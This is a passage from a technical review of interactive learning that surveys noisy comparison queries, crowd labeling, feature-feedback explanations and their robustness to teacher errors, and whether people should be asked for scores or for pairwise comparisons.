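ADGAC corrects labels, but cone inference also needs correct comparisons. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, by Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan, shows how to get them from a teacher who answers each question correctly with probability at least ½ + λ. Her mistakes on different questions are independent, but she gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. The learner therefore has to check each answer against answers about other films.

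The learner first sorts a sample of n films into the order that contradicts the fewest of her answers. An earlier theorem by Braverman and Mossel guarantees that, with high probability, every film in this order is within some multiple of log n places of its true position, so only films close together can be in the wrong order. The learner then draws a second sample and inserts each new film by comparing it with whole blocks of the sorted list and following the majority of her answers. It applies the inference step only to films from this second sample that are well separated from each other and from the boundary. It inserts the new films independently because the argument about the 31st film works only if adding one film leaves the positions of the others unchanged.

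Inference still saves questions when some comparisons are wrong. If the inference dimension k is finite, the number of questions grows with k log(1/ε)/λ¹⁰, ignoring smaller factors. For halfspaces on log-concave data, the number is about d log³(1/ε)/λ¹⁰. With high probability the learner makes no labeling errors, though it may still say "I don't know" about a small share of films. Labels alone can't achieve this on a circle containing infinitely many points, even with a perfect teacher, because any finite set of questions will almost surely miss a single disliked film.

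Because of the factor λ¹⁰, a drop in the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 75% multiplies the bound by about 110. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the exponent in its bound grows roughly with 1/λ⁵.

The results are weaker when comparisons between films of nearly equal value become random. The number of questions must then grow as a power of 1/ε, even for half-planes. The new bound improves on an earlier bound for labels alone only when κ is between 1 and 15/14. The authors regard reliability as the main benefit of comparisons in this setting.

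### Asking a crowd

A learner with many teachers can ask several of them the same question. Awasthi et al. (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, studied crowds in which some workers always label correctly and the rest may answer in any way. They found that a constant number of labels per example is enough on average. Shen and Zeng (2020), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons*, added comparisons, assuming that more than half the workers are perfect at labeling and more than half are perfect at comparing.

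The simplest version sorts all the examples, taking a majority vote on every comparison, and then finds the cutoff by binary search. A longer list gives more chances for a vote to be wrong, so each comparison needs more workers. Shen and Zeng avoid this by training three classifiers. They sort only a small sample to train the first. To find its mistakes, they compare each new example with two reference examples on either side of the boundary, and train the second classifier on a mixture of the first one's mistakes and successes. The third learns from examples on which the first two disagree. If each is wrong on at most 5% of the kind of example it was trained for, a majority vote of the three is wrong on at most 0.73% of all examples.

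This reduces the number of labels from about d/ε to about log(d/ε), but it also takes about d/ε comparisons, so the total is no lower than with labels alone. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, point out that this is unavoidable in general, because Kane and colleagues' lower bound shows that some data require at least on the order of d + 1/ε questions. Large savings in the total depend on conditions such as a margin or well-spread data, which the crowd algorithms do not assume. Replacing labels with comparisons is still useful if comparisons need less expertise. In Zeng and Shen's example, specialists must decide which hospital patients need intensive care, but junior doctors can say which of two patients is sicker.

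Majority votes fail when most people share a mistake. Zeng and Shen cite a study in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Their algorithm therefore adds an expert who is always right. Suppose only 20% of workers are reliable. If nearly all workers agree on an answer, some reliable ones must be among them, so the learner accepts it. If agreement is weaker, the learner can ask the expert and drop the workers who were wrong. The number of expert answers doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, but the reliable workers must be very accurate, with an error rate below 1.25% when they make up 20% of the crowd. The approach also assumes one correct answer for everybody, as in medical diagnosis, so it doesn't suit questions of taste, such as which films people like.

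### Asking for an example of a class

Other rich questions also lose power under noise. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) analyzes class-conditional queries, in which the learner shows the teacher a set of examples and asks for one that belongs to a given class, if there is one. People can scan a hundred thumbnails for a house much faster than they can label every picture. With a perfect teacher, one such question, "Which of these films do you dislike?", also solves the problem of the circle.

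The noise rate, η, is the share of the teacher's labels that even the best rule in the class gets wrong. To bring its error within ε of that rate, a learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² class-conditional queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, while passive learning needs about dη/ε² labels. With η at 10% and ε at 1%, that means about 100d queries instead of 1,000d labels. Learning is still fast early on, when about d log(1/ε) queries bring the error down to roughly ten times the noise rate, but the remaining improvement takes many more queries.

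Balcan and Hanneke's proof uses a hard case from *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008). One example is very common and has an obvious label, while the others are rare and the teacher's labels for them are nearly random. A learner can therefore find a rare example labeled "disliked" by asking for labels until one comes up. At these noise levels that takes about 2.4 labels on average, so the richer query can't be worth much more than 2.4 ordinary labels.

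Invented examples also become less useful. On bell-curve data, a learner with a perfect teacher can quickly find the rarer class by asking about points extremely far from the center. But these points are so improbable that adversarial noise can corrupt every answer about them. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the learner then needs on the order of 1/p questions (or 1/ε, if smaller) just to deal with this problem, where p is the share of the rarer class.

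Balcan and Hanneke believed that labels alone could match the factor of η only for certain classes. Hanneke (2025) has since proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that active learning with labels achieves it for every class, at least in the leading term of the bound. Class-conditional queries therefore have little advantage over well-chosen label queries when noise is high, but they still have a larger one when errors are rare. If every label has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, Balcan and Hanneke's results imply that class-conditional queries can reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to about 100.

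## What do explanations add to a label, and what if an explanation is wrong?

An explanation often takes the teacher little more effort than a label, because she already has the reason in mind. If all her explanations are accurate, the learner can learn with few mistakes even when it must choose among an unlimited number of features. But a wrong explanation, or a wrong label that later explanations depend on, can do more damage than an error in label-only learning. The evidence is almost entirely mathematical, and very little of it comes from human teachers.

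### Features that suggest a class

A predictive feature is one that makes a class more likely. *Learning with feature feedback* (Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017) gives the example of a teacher who sorts documents by subject. She labels one document "politics" and highlights a predictive word she has already read, "filibuster". The learner must then determine how far to generalize. A rule about that word alone would rarely apply, because few political documents mention a filibuster. But the word may also indicate a topic, which is a set of words that tend to appear together, such as "filibuster", "Congress" and "senator".

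In their model, each topic either belongs to one class or is uninformative. A document mixes several topics, and its label is the class of one of its informative topics, picked at random in proportion to each topic's share of the document. If two documents are both half about topic A and half about topic B but have different labels, the learner can conclude that A and B belong to different classes, but not which belongs to which. From labels alone, the learner has to combine many such clues, and finding even one assignment of topics to classes that could have produced the data is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no fast method to exist.

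Highlighted words make it easy to learn which class each topic belongs to. Each time the teacher labels a document "politics" and highlights "filibuster", the learner records a vote for politics on every topic the word indicates. Once a topic has enough votes, the learner assigns it the class with the most votes, provided that class has at least a fixed share of them.

Voting also makes the method tolerant of random errors. If the required share is 10%, the guarantee holds as long as each vote on an informative topic has at least a 20% chance of going to the right class and at most a 5% chance of going to any particular wrong class. The teacher can therefore highlight many irrelevant words, as long as she doesn't keep connecting a topic to the same wrong class. The guarantee is very conservative. With 20 classes and 200 topics, as in one of the paper's experiments, it requires about 680 votes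 per topic for 95% certainty, while the experiment used two.

Poulis and Dasgupta tested this method and others on six text collections with a simulated teacher, which highlighted words that a classifier had already found predictive. Highlighting a few words helped considerably over the first 500 documents, especially at the start. When the simulated teacher highlighted any word that indicated the class at least half the time, the extra words did some harm once labels were plentiful. Raising the threshold to 90% reduced the harm.

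Poulis and Dasgupta also asked five people to label 50 newsgroup posts from five classes and pick out helpful words. In four classes, the chosen words indicated the right class 83% to 98% of the time on average, compared with 66% to 82% for the words people did not choose. In the fifth class, items for sale, the chosen words did worse, 63% compared with 76% for the others, because some people mistook advertisements for posts about computer graphics or cars. The researchers expect such mistakes to matter less with more labels and more annotators, but that holds only if most annotators don't make the same mistakes. The study did not measure how much faster a system learns from the chosen words.

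### Features that separate two examples

A discriminative feature only has to distinguish two examples from each other. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues describe a learner that mistakes a seahorse for a mammal because it seems similar to a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish because it lives in water. Whales also live in water, so the feature doesn't prove that an animal is a fish, but it does distinguish seahorses from horses.

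1. A new animal arrives.
2. The learner predicts its class and cites an earlier animal of that class as its reason, for example "a mammal, like the horse".
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class and a feature that the new animal has and the cited animal lacks. The feature can be a negative one, such as having no backbone.

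The theory assumes that the teacher has m groups of animals in mind and that the learner doesn't know these groups. All members of a group belong to the same class, but a class can contain several groups. For any two groups from different classes, there is a single feature that every member of one group has and no member of the other does. The teacher always names a feature of this kind, so her explanation covers two whole groups, not just the two animals.

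The learner keeps a list of rules, each built from one animal, and uses the first rule that fits. If none fits, it falls back on the class of the very first animal. Suppose the groups are land mammals, sea mammals, fish and birds, and the first animal is a horse. The learner might then make these mistakes:

| New animal | Learner's answer | Teacher's correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
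| Seahorse | Mammal, like the horse | Fish, because it lives in water | New rule: lives in water → fish |
| Hawk | Mammal, like the horse | Bird, because it has feathers | New rule: has feathers → bird |
| Dolphin | Fish, like the seahorse | Mammal, because it gives milk | Fish rule becomes: lives in water, gives no milk → fish |
| Penguin | Fish, like the seahorse | Bird, because it has feathers | Fish rule becomes: lives in water, gives no milk, has no feathers → fish |

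After these four mistakes, the learner classifies every animal in the four groups correctly.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the learner never makes more than m² mistakes, whatever order the animals come in. The teacher's features separate whole groups, so every condition in the seahorse's rule is true of all fish. The rule therefore always fits every fish, and the learner never needs a second rule for the same group, so there are at most m rules.

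Each condition also excludes a whole group from a rule. Once the fish rule includes "gives no milk", no sea mammal fits it again. Each group can therefore add at most one condition to a rule, so no rule has more than m conditions. Every mistake adds exactly one condition, either by extending a rule or by starting a new one, so there are at most m² mistakes. A more careful count gives (m − 1)², because the first animal's group never needs a rule and no group adds a condition to its own rule.

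The bound doesn't depend on how many features the teacher can choose from, even if there are infinitely many. It is also close to the worst case, since some sequences of animals force this algorithm to make at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes. With ten groups, that is 36 mistakes, compared with an upper bound of 100.

No other algorithm can do much better. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, construct a problem in which a coin toss decides which of two features separates each pair of groups. With m groups there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each explanation reveals the feature for only one pair. The learner has to guess on pairs that haven't been explained yet, so it makes on the order of m² mistakes.

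A teacher who reuses her explanations makes learning easier. If she uses only k different features, no rule can have more than k conditions, and the bound falls from m² to km, or from 100 to 40 with ten groups and four features.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried the algorithm on Zoo, a standard dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, with 21 yes-or-no features. A program acted as the teacher and picked at random among the features that separated the two animals. In the run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes before it settled on a list of eight rules. One rule, "two legs → bird", also fits a girl included in the dataset, but "gives milk → mammal" comes earlier in the list and applies to her first. They report no comparison with a learner given only labels, so the run doesn't show how many mistakes the explanations prevented.

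### Formulas that are hard to learn from labels

The groups can come from many kinds of rule. In a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, each endpoint is a group. The feature that separates two groups is the question where their paths split. A learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes in learning a tree with m endpoints.

The same idea works for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which list alternatives and require an example to meet all the conditions of at least one. For example, a film teacher might like "westerns without gunfights, or comedies with subtitles". People seem to use such rules naturally, but Dasgupta and colleagues cite results showing that, in general, DNF formulas are computationally intractable to learn from labels alone.

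The difficulty is more in the computation than in the amount of information. Suppose the teacher's formula has ten alternatives, each with 20 conditions drawn from 1,000 features, so that there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible alternatives. A learner that always predicted with the majority of the remaining formulas would make at most about 1,600 mistakes, but it would have to track impossibly many formulas. The label "liked" doesn't show which alternative the film satisfied or which of its features mattered.

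Each explanation identifies one relevant feature, so the learner can build each alternative one condition at a time. Dasgupta and colleagues give a variant of their algorithm for DNF formulas that makes at most m(k + 1) mistakes, where m is now the number of alternatives and k the number of conditions in each. That is at most one mistake per alternative plus one for each of its conditions. For the formula above, the limit is 210 mistakes, and each requires only a small change to the rules.

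The formulas that fit the original protocol exactly are called separable DNF formulas. Each class has its own list of alternatives, and for any two alternatives from different classes, there is at least one feature that one requires and the other forbids. The teacher names that feature. An ordinary DNF formula needs the variant because it describes only the films she likes and treats everything else as disliked.

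### One mistake instead of infinitely many

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) also covers teachers who don't think in groups. It defines a teacher by two functions. One gives the label of every example, and the other gives the feature she would name for each pair of a new example and a cited one. A teacher class is a set of such teachers, and the learner knows only that the real teacher belongs to it.

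The discriminative feature feedback (DFF) dimension measures the difficulty of a teacher class. It is the largest number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of examples and teacher feedback can force on every deterministic learner, given the labeled examples it starts with. The formal definition uses a tree of possible interactions. Each branch stands for an answer the learner could give, every answer turns out to be wrong, and each path from top to bottom has to fit some teacher in the class. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

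For each possible answer, the best learner considers the largest dimension that the remaining set of teachers could have after a correction, and it gives the answer for which this is smallest. Every mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the initial dimension. For a model much like the DNF formulas above, Bar Oz and colleagues show that the dimension is at most mk. With ten alternatives of 20 conditions each, the learner makes at most 200 mistakes, slightly fewer than the earlier algorithm's 210.

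When the teacher gives only labels, the corresponding quantity is the Littlestone dimension. The two quantities are equal if her explanations are useless, as when she explains every answer with "because it is this particular film". But the gap between them can be as large as possible. Suppose there are infinitely many features, and the teacher likes exactly the films with one particular feature, such as horses. When the learner is wrong, she explains that the film has or lacks that feature. The learner starts with two reference films, one with every feature, which she likes, and one with none, which she dislikes.

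With explanations, the learner predicts that the teacher dislikes each film, citing the film with no features as its explanation, until a prediction is wrong. The teacher then gives horses as the feature that distinguishes the two films, and the learner makes no more mistakes. The DFF dimension is 1.

A learner that gets only labels may be shown a film that has every second feature still in question. Whatever the learner predicts, the opposite label is possible and leaves infinitely many features in question. The next film can have every second one of those, and so on. In the worst case the learner is wrong about every film forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

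The contrast is much smaller when the list of features is finite. With 1,024 features, a label-only learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most ten mistakes. The example also depends on the teacher having a single reason and naming it correctly. If she likes films with horses but says "because it's a western", the learner will adopt the wrong rule.

### What a wrong answer costs

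The learner in the animal example also treats every explanation as correct. Suppose it correctly classifies a freshwater eel as "a fish, like the seahorse", but the teacher mistakes the eel for a water snake and replies "a reptile, because it has scales". Seahorses have bony plates instead of scales, so the feature separates the two animals, and the learner adds "has no scales" to its fish rule.

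When a herring arrives, the rule no longer fits, so the learner calls it a mammal. The teacher corrects this with "a fish, because it lives in water", and the learner starts a second fish rule with that single condition. It will then mistake the next dolphin for a fish, as it did before, so one wrong answer has caused two more mistakes. With more groups it could cause many more, because the new rule gains conditions only one at a time.

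Dasgupta and Sabato call an example an exception if the teacher's answer about it doesn't fit the groups. She may have made an error, or the animal may be unusual, like the platypus. One response is to treat her answers as correct and add groups for the exceptions, but this can require a huge number of groups.

Suppose a teacher likes every film except one, which has none of the listed features. Without that film, one group is enough. Once it is included, two films that each have a single, different feature can't share a group, because no one feature separates both of them from the disliked film. With 1,000 features, this one exception raises the number of groups from one to at least 1,001, and the m² bound from one mistake to about a million.

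Their own algorithm keeps the m groups and limits the influence of exceptions. It adds a condition to a rule only after enough mistakes have named the same feature. It also deletes any rule that acquires too many conditions or attracts too many different features, since a sound rule never would. The number of mistakes it makes is at most

(m + r)((s + 1)(m − 1) + r + 2),

where r is the number of exceptions and s is the largest number of them that lead the teacher to name the same feature against the same rule. The bound grows with the square of r even if s is small.

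*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) reduces this to m(m − 1) + mr with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm adds conditions immediately, as the original does, but deletes a rule once the rule has m conditions. A sound rule never reaches m conditions, because at most m − 1 other groups can add a condition to it. Each exception can spoil at most one rule, either by starting a bad one or by adding a bad condition to a sound one. The algorithm therefore creates at most m + r rules, and each spoiled rule causes at most m mistakes before it is deleted.

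Each exception can add even fewer mistakes if every class consists of a single group. The learner then knows that the herring and the seahorse are in the same group, so it can use the herring to rule out "has no scales" as a condition and keep the rest of the rule. A randomized algorithm based on this idea makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6r mistakes on average. Sabato leaves open whether the number of mistakes per exception can stay constant when a class can have several groups.

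With ten groups, the bounds are as follows:

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato, all exceptions share a feature | Dasgupta and Sabato, no exceptions share a feature | Sabato, general | Sabato, one group per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 20 | 6,330 | 1,200 | 290 | 300 |
| 100 | 111,210 | 13,200 | 1,090 | 780 |

When exceptions keep arriving at a steady rate, the share of wrong predictions matters more than the total. Suppose there are m = 10 groups, examples arrive at random, and 1% of them are exceptions. Sabato's simple algorithm then guarantees that in the long run at most about 10% of predictions are wrong, which is m times the exception rate. The corresponding guarantee from Dasgupta and Sabato can be as weak as m² times the exception rate, which is 100% here and so guarantees nothing.

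A second algorithm by Sabato gets the error rate down to the exception rate itself. It first collects the features that the teacher names often, then gathers labels and finds the list of rules over those features that best fits the labels. Rare features, which may come from exceptions, are dropped in the first stage. But the bound on the number of examples grows with m⁴/α³, where m is the number of groups and α is the permitted gap between the error rate and the exception rate. For ten groups and a gap of one percentage point, that is about ten billion examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and no fast version of the algorithm is known.

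These papers don't show how many exceptions a human teacher would cause. The only experiment in the four papers on discriminative features is the Zoo run, whose teacher was a program that never gave a wrong label or a false feature. A person might easily name a feature that separates two animals but not their groups, and each such answer would count as an exception. For example, she could say that a seahorse is small, unlike a horse, but some mammals, such as mice, are also small, and some fish, such as tuna, are not.

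### When a wrong label spoils later explanations

A learner for any teacher class can handle exceptions by restarting. If the DFF dimension is d and the learner has made d + 1 mistakes since its last restart, at least one of the teacher's answers in that time must have been wrong, so the learner discards everything and starts again. With r exceptions there can be at most r restarts, so the learner makes at most (r + 1)d + r mistakes in total. Bar Oz and colleagues note that this also works for many other kinds of feedback.

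Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some teacher classes, any learner that uses explanations must make at least (r + 1)d − r − 2 mistakes in the worst case. That is almost as many as a learner makes by restarting, which can discard everything it has learned each time an answer is wrong. Learners that use only labels do much better. If the Littlestone dimension is also d, their best mistake bound is r plus a term of order √(rd) + d, so when there are many wrong labels, each one adds only about one mistake.

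Their proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. Suppose someone wants to divide a secret number among several people so that any two of them can recover it, but one alone learns nothing. She draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require more people, she uses a curve that takes more points to determine. Shamir's scheme uses whole numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, which ensures that having too few points doesn't make any secret more likely than another.

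In the teacher class that Bar Oz and colleagues construct, the secret is the number of the teacher's labeling rule in a list of all possible rules. Every film that the learner can cite has its own curve. When the learner cites a film as liked and the teacher dislikes the new film, the teacher's explanation includes one point on the cited film's curve. That curve encodes the secret if the teacher truly likes the cited film, and a meaningless number otherwise.

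With a perfect teacher, the learner makes at most d mistakes. Its first mistake gives it a film the teacher likes. It then cites that film every time and gains one point from each further mistake. After d − 1 points, it knows the teacher's entire rule.

Suppose she mistakenly says that she likes a film she actually dislikes. The learner cites that film and collects points that look normal. It can't detect the problem until it has made d − 1 mistakes, because any smaller number of points is compatible with every rule. If it switches to another film, it has to start over, because points from different curves can't be combined. In the worst case, the learner wastes d − 1 mistakes on each of r wrongly labeled films, then makes about d − 1 more on a film she really likes. Ignoring the explanations doesn't help, because in this class the learner can infer almost nothing from her past labels about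 the films she hasn't yet labeled.

With d = 10, wrong answers in 2.5% of rounds can cause wrong predictions in more than 22% of rounds, however long the learning goes on. The error rate of a label-only learner with a Littlestone dimension of 10 would approach 2.5%.

Wrong labels are easier to recover from than wrong explanations because a label doesn't depend on what the learner predicted. A learner can keep many candidate rules, check them against each new label, and give less weight to those that disagree with it. But an explanation depends on the film the learner cites, and the learner never finds out what the teacher would have said about a different one. The same teacher also labels the cited films, so one wrong label can make a series of later explanations useless, even if she gives each of them exactly as the protocol requires.

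The secret-sharing class is artificial, since no person would explain her taste in films with points on a curve. Other classes tolerate a teacher's errors much better. Suppose a learner with a perfect teacher makes about 100 mistakes on each of three problems. In the first, the explanations are useless and the learner relies on labels, so each exception adds about one mistake. In the second, the teacher thinks in groups. The 100 mistakes then correspond to roughly ten groups, and each exception adds at most about ten mistakes with Sabato's algorithm. In the third, the secret-sharing class, each exception adds about 99. The DFF dimension is about the same in all three, so it can't be used to predict how well a learner will cope with a fallible teacher. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which property of a problem can.

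## Is it better to ask people for scores or for comparisons?

People can usually compare items faster than they can score them, and they tend to make fewer mistakes. But a single score can carry more information than a single comparison. The better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, how far apart the items are in quality, and whether the same person judges all of them.

### Why scores are not automatically better

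There is a simple argument that scores can never be worse than comparisons. If the film teacher gives one film a 7 and another a 4, the learner can work out that she prefers the first, and by how much. Processing data can't add information to it, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality, so comparisons derived from scores can't be more useful than the scores themselves.

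The argument is correct for comparisons that the learner derives from scores, but it doesn't apply to comparisons that the teacher makes directly, because she may not make them by scoring both films in her head and subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied both kinds of comparison using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to give either scores or comparisons. In one task, some workers estimated the distance between two cities in miles, while others chose which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons of consecutive items and counted the errors in both groups, counting a tie as half an error.

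Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, later revised several of the figures, and the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, repeats the revised ones:

| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
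| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so for those the table shows how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all seven. But the times are for a whole task. Workers who compared saw the items in pairs and may have given fewer answers, so the time saved per answer may be smaller.

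The original paper reported a much larger difference for city distances. Scores put the cities in the wrong order 46% of the time and took 305 seconds, while comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds. Another result, which is the same in all versions, fits the original 46% error rate better. When the researchers combined five workers' distance estimates, the ranking had an average Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.085, so only about 54% of pairs were in the right order. Workers who each order 80% of pairs correctly should do much better together, unless the consecutive items were unusually easy to compare or a few wild estimates dominated the averages. Whichever error rate is right, the experiments show that people's direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons derived from their scores.

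### How much noise each format can have

A comparison has only two possible results, so it can convey less than a score even when people make fewer errors per answer. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the formats mathematically. They assume that each of d items has a true quality between −B and B. A score equals the item's quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the teacher picks the first item if its quality minus the second item's, plus a random error with standard deviation σ, is positive. This is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one.

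The learner collects n answers, spread evenly over all items or all pairs. The minimax error is the error of the best possible method in the worst case. When n is large, Shah and colleagues give these values for the average squared error per item:

- Scores: dσ_c²/n
- Comparisons: between 0.0008κ · dσ²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ²/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)), and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The error has the factor d/n in both formats, so doubling the answers halves the error and doubling the items doubles it. Which format is better therefore depends only on σ_c, σ and B, not on the number of items or answers.

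The spread B matters because comparisons of very unequal items have predictable results. If the teacher always prefers one film to another, the learner can't tell whether the gap between them is large or enormous. In the Thurstone model, comparing two films whose qualities differ by 3σ gives only about 1/44 as much information about the size of the gap as comparing two nearly equal films. Scores avoid this problem if the scale is long enough.

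Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot study. The designer collects a few scores and comparisons for items whose true values are known, estimates the noise level of each format, and uses the bounds to choose between them. But the bounds are too far apart to decide most cases. Since κ is at most ¼, 5/κ² is at least 80, so σ_c must be at least about nine times σ before the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better.

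A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold when the items are close in quality. The error per item with comparisons is then about (π/4) · dσ²/n, so for the same number of answers, comparisons are better if σ is less than about 1.13σ_c. If the teacher compared films by scoring both in her head and subtracting, the two errors would combine to give σ = √2σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c, and comparisons would have 57% more squared error than scores. *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* concludes from the Mechanical Turk tasks only that σ is below √2σ_c. If σ is between 1.13σ_c and 1.41σ_c, direct comparisons are more accurate than subtracted scores, but asking for scores is still better for the same number of answers.

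Suppose the pilot shows that the teacher's scores have a standard deviation of one point around the true values. If two films' true values are one point apart, ranking them by their scores would put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. If she misorders such films less than about 19% of the time when she compares them directly, comparisons are better for films of similar quality. If she can also give two comparisons in the time it takes to give one score, comparisons are better even if she misorders such films 24% of the time.

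The Mechanical Turk data show the same trade-off. For the three tasks that allowed it, Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers in each format, 100 times over, and compared the estimates with the true values:

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
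| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparisons produced better rankings than scores in all three tasks. Scores gave slightly better estimates of the amounts themselves in the spelling-mistake task, where the two formats had similar error rates. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger when a designer needs only a ranking than when they need to know how good each item is.

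### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of format. The formula for comparisons assumes that the teacher compares every pair equally often, but 20 films make 190 pairs, and a designer might prefer to use fewer. A chain, in which she compares the first film with the second, the second with the third, and so on, uses only 19. But the learner can then estimate the difference between the first and last films only by adding up 19 separate estimates, and their errors add up too.

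Shah and colleagues show that a chain makes the error per item grow at least as fast as d²/n instead of d/n. The same is true if the films form two groups linked by only one pair, because the learner can then estimate the gap between the groups only from that pair. Comparing every film with one reference film keeps the error on the order of d/n. So does comparing each film with a few others, as long as the pairs form a connected network without bottlenecks. Shah and colleagues recommend such a network when the learner can ask for only a few comparisons, since it doesn't require asking about every pair.

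They also conjecture that the error is proportional to a quantity computable from the network of pairs. Lee and Courtade confirmed one direction of this conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. For 20 films of nearly equal quality, this quantity implies that a chain needs about seven times as many comparisons as an even spread over all pairs, the two groups with a single link about four times as many, and the single reference film about twice as many.

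Shah and colleagues tested five networks on judgments of areas, ages and distances, with 140 Mechanical Turk workers for each of the three tasks. As the theory predicts, using all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest.

### Raters who use the scale differently

The model for scores assumes that errors average out to zero. That assumption is doubtful when several people give scores, because one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. This problem, called miscalibration, is the most common reason for preferring comparisons.

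*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with experts on Chinese painting. Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of the same paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons than from scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 for complete agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of aspect and kind of painting.

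The experts also made far more comparisons (45,900) than scores (3,750). Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both formats had the same number of judgments. But the experts compared only paintings of the same kind, so the comparisons can't show whether the landscapes are better than the figure paintings. The researchers therefore used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points on the scale. These fixed points reduced the average difference between two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.282 points to 0.157. A few reliable scores can thus provide the absolute level that comparisons lack.

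### What miscalibrated scores can still reveal

Even if nothing is known about how people use the scale, their scores contain useful information beyond the order of each person's scores. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, contrary to what many researchers believe. They assume that each rater can turn an item's true quality into a score in any way that gives better items higher scores.

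In the simplest case, there are two films and two raters, and each rater scores a different film, assigned at random. Each rater gives only one score, so a learner that uses only the order of each rater's scores has to guess which film is better. Choosing the film with the higher score is no better than guessing in the worst case. If one rater always gives higher scores than the other, this rule always picks that rater's film, which is the better one half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. With more raters, comparing the two films' average or median scores doesn't guarantee an improvement over guessing either.

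They solve this by choosing the higher-scoring film with a probability that grows with the difference between the scores. If the scores differ by x, one suitable probability is ½(1 + x/(1 + x)). Suppose one film has a quality of 7 and the other a 5. One rater reports the true quality and the other adds 3 points.

- If the generous rater gets the better film, the scores are 10 and 5. The difference is 5, so the learner picks the better film with a probability of about 92%.
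- If the generous rater gets the worse film, the scores are 7 and 8. The difference is only 1, so the learner picks the worse film with a probability of 75% and the better one with a probability of 25%.

On average the learner is right about 58% of the time. The method always beats guessing because both raters give the better film a higher score than they would give the worse one. If we subtract the worse film's score from the better film's score under each assignment, the two differences therefore add up to more than zero. Either both are positive, or the positive one is larger in magnitude than the other.

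Wang and Shah extend the idea to rankings of many items. Their method first uses the order in which each rater ranks the items, then uses the scores to decide between neighboring items that those orders don't settle. If all true rankings are equally likely, this method finds the exact ranking more often than any method that uses only order.

The improvement can be small, and the randomized method can do worse than always picking the higher score when the raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated raters, picking the higher score was never wrong, but one version of the randomized method was right only about 62% of the time. With one biased rater, it was right about 55% of the time and the simpler rule 50%. Wang and Shah have in mind careful raters such as conference reviewers, and they exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings.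 If one such reviewer can judge both items, a direct comparison is enough. The result therefore supports keeping the scores when different people have to judge different items, but not replacing comparisons with scores in general.

### Learning how to act from scores or comparisons

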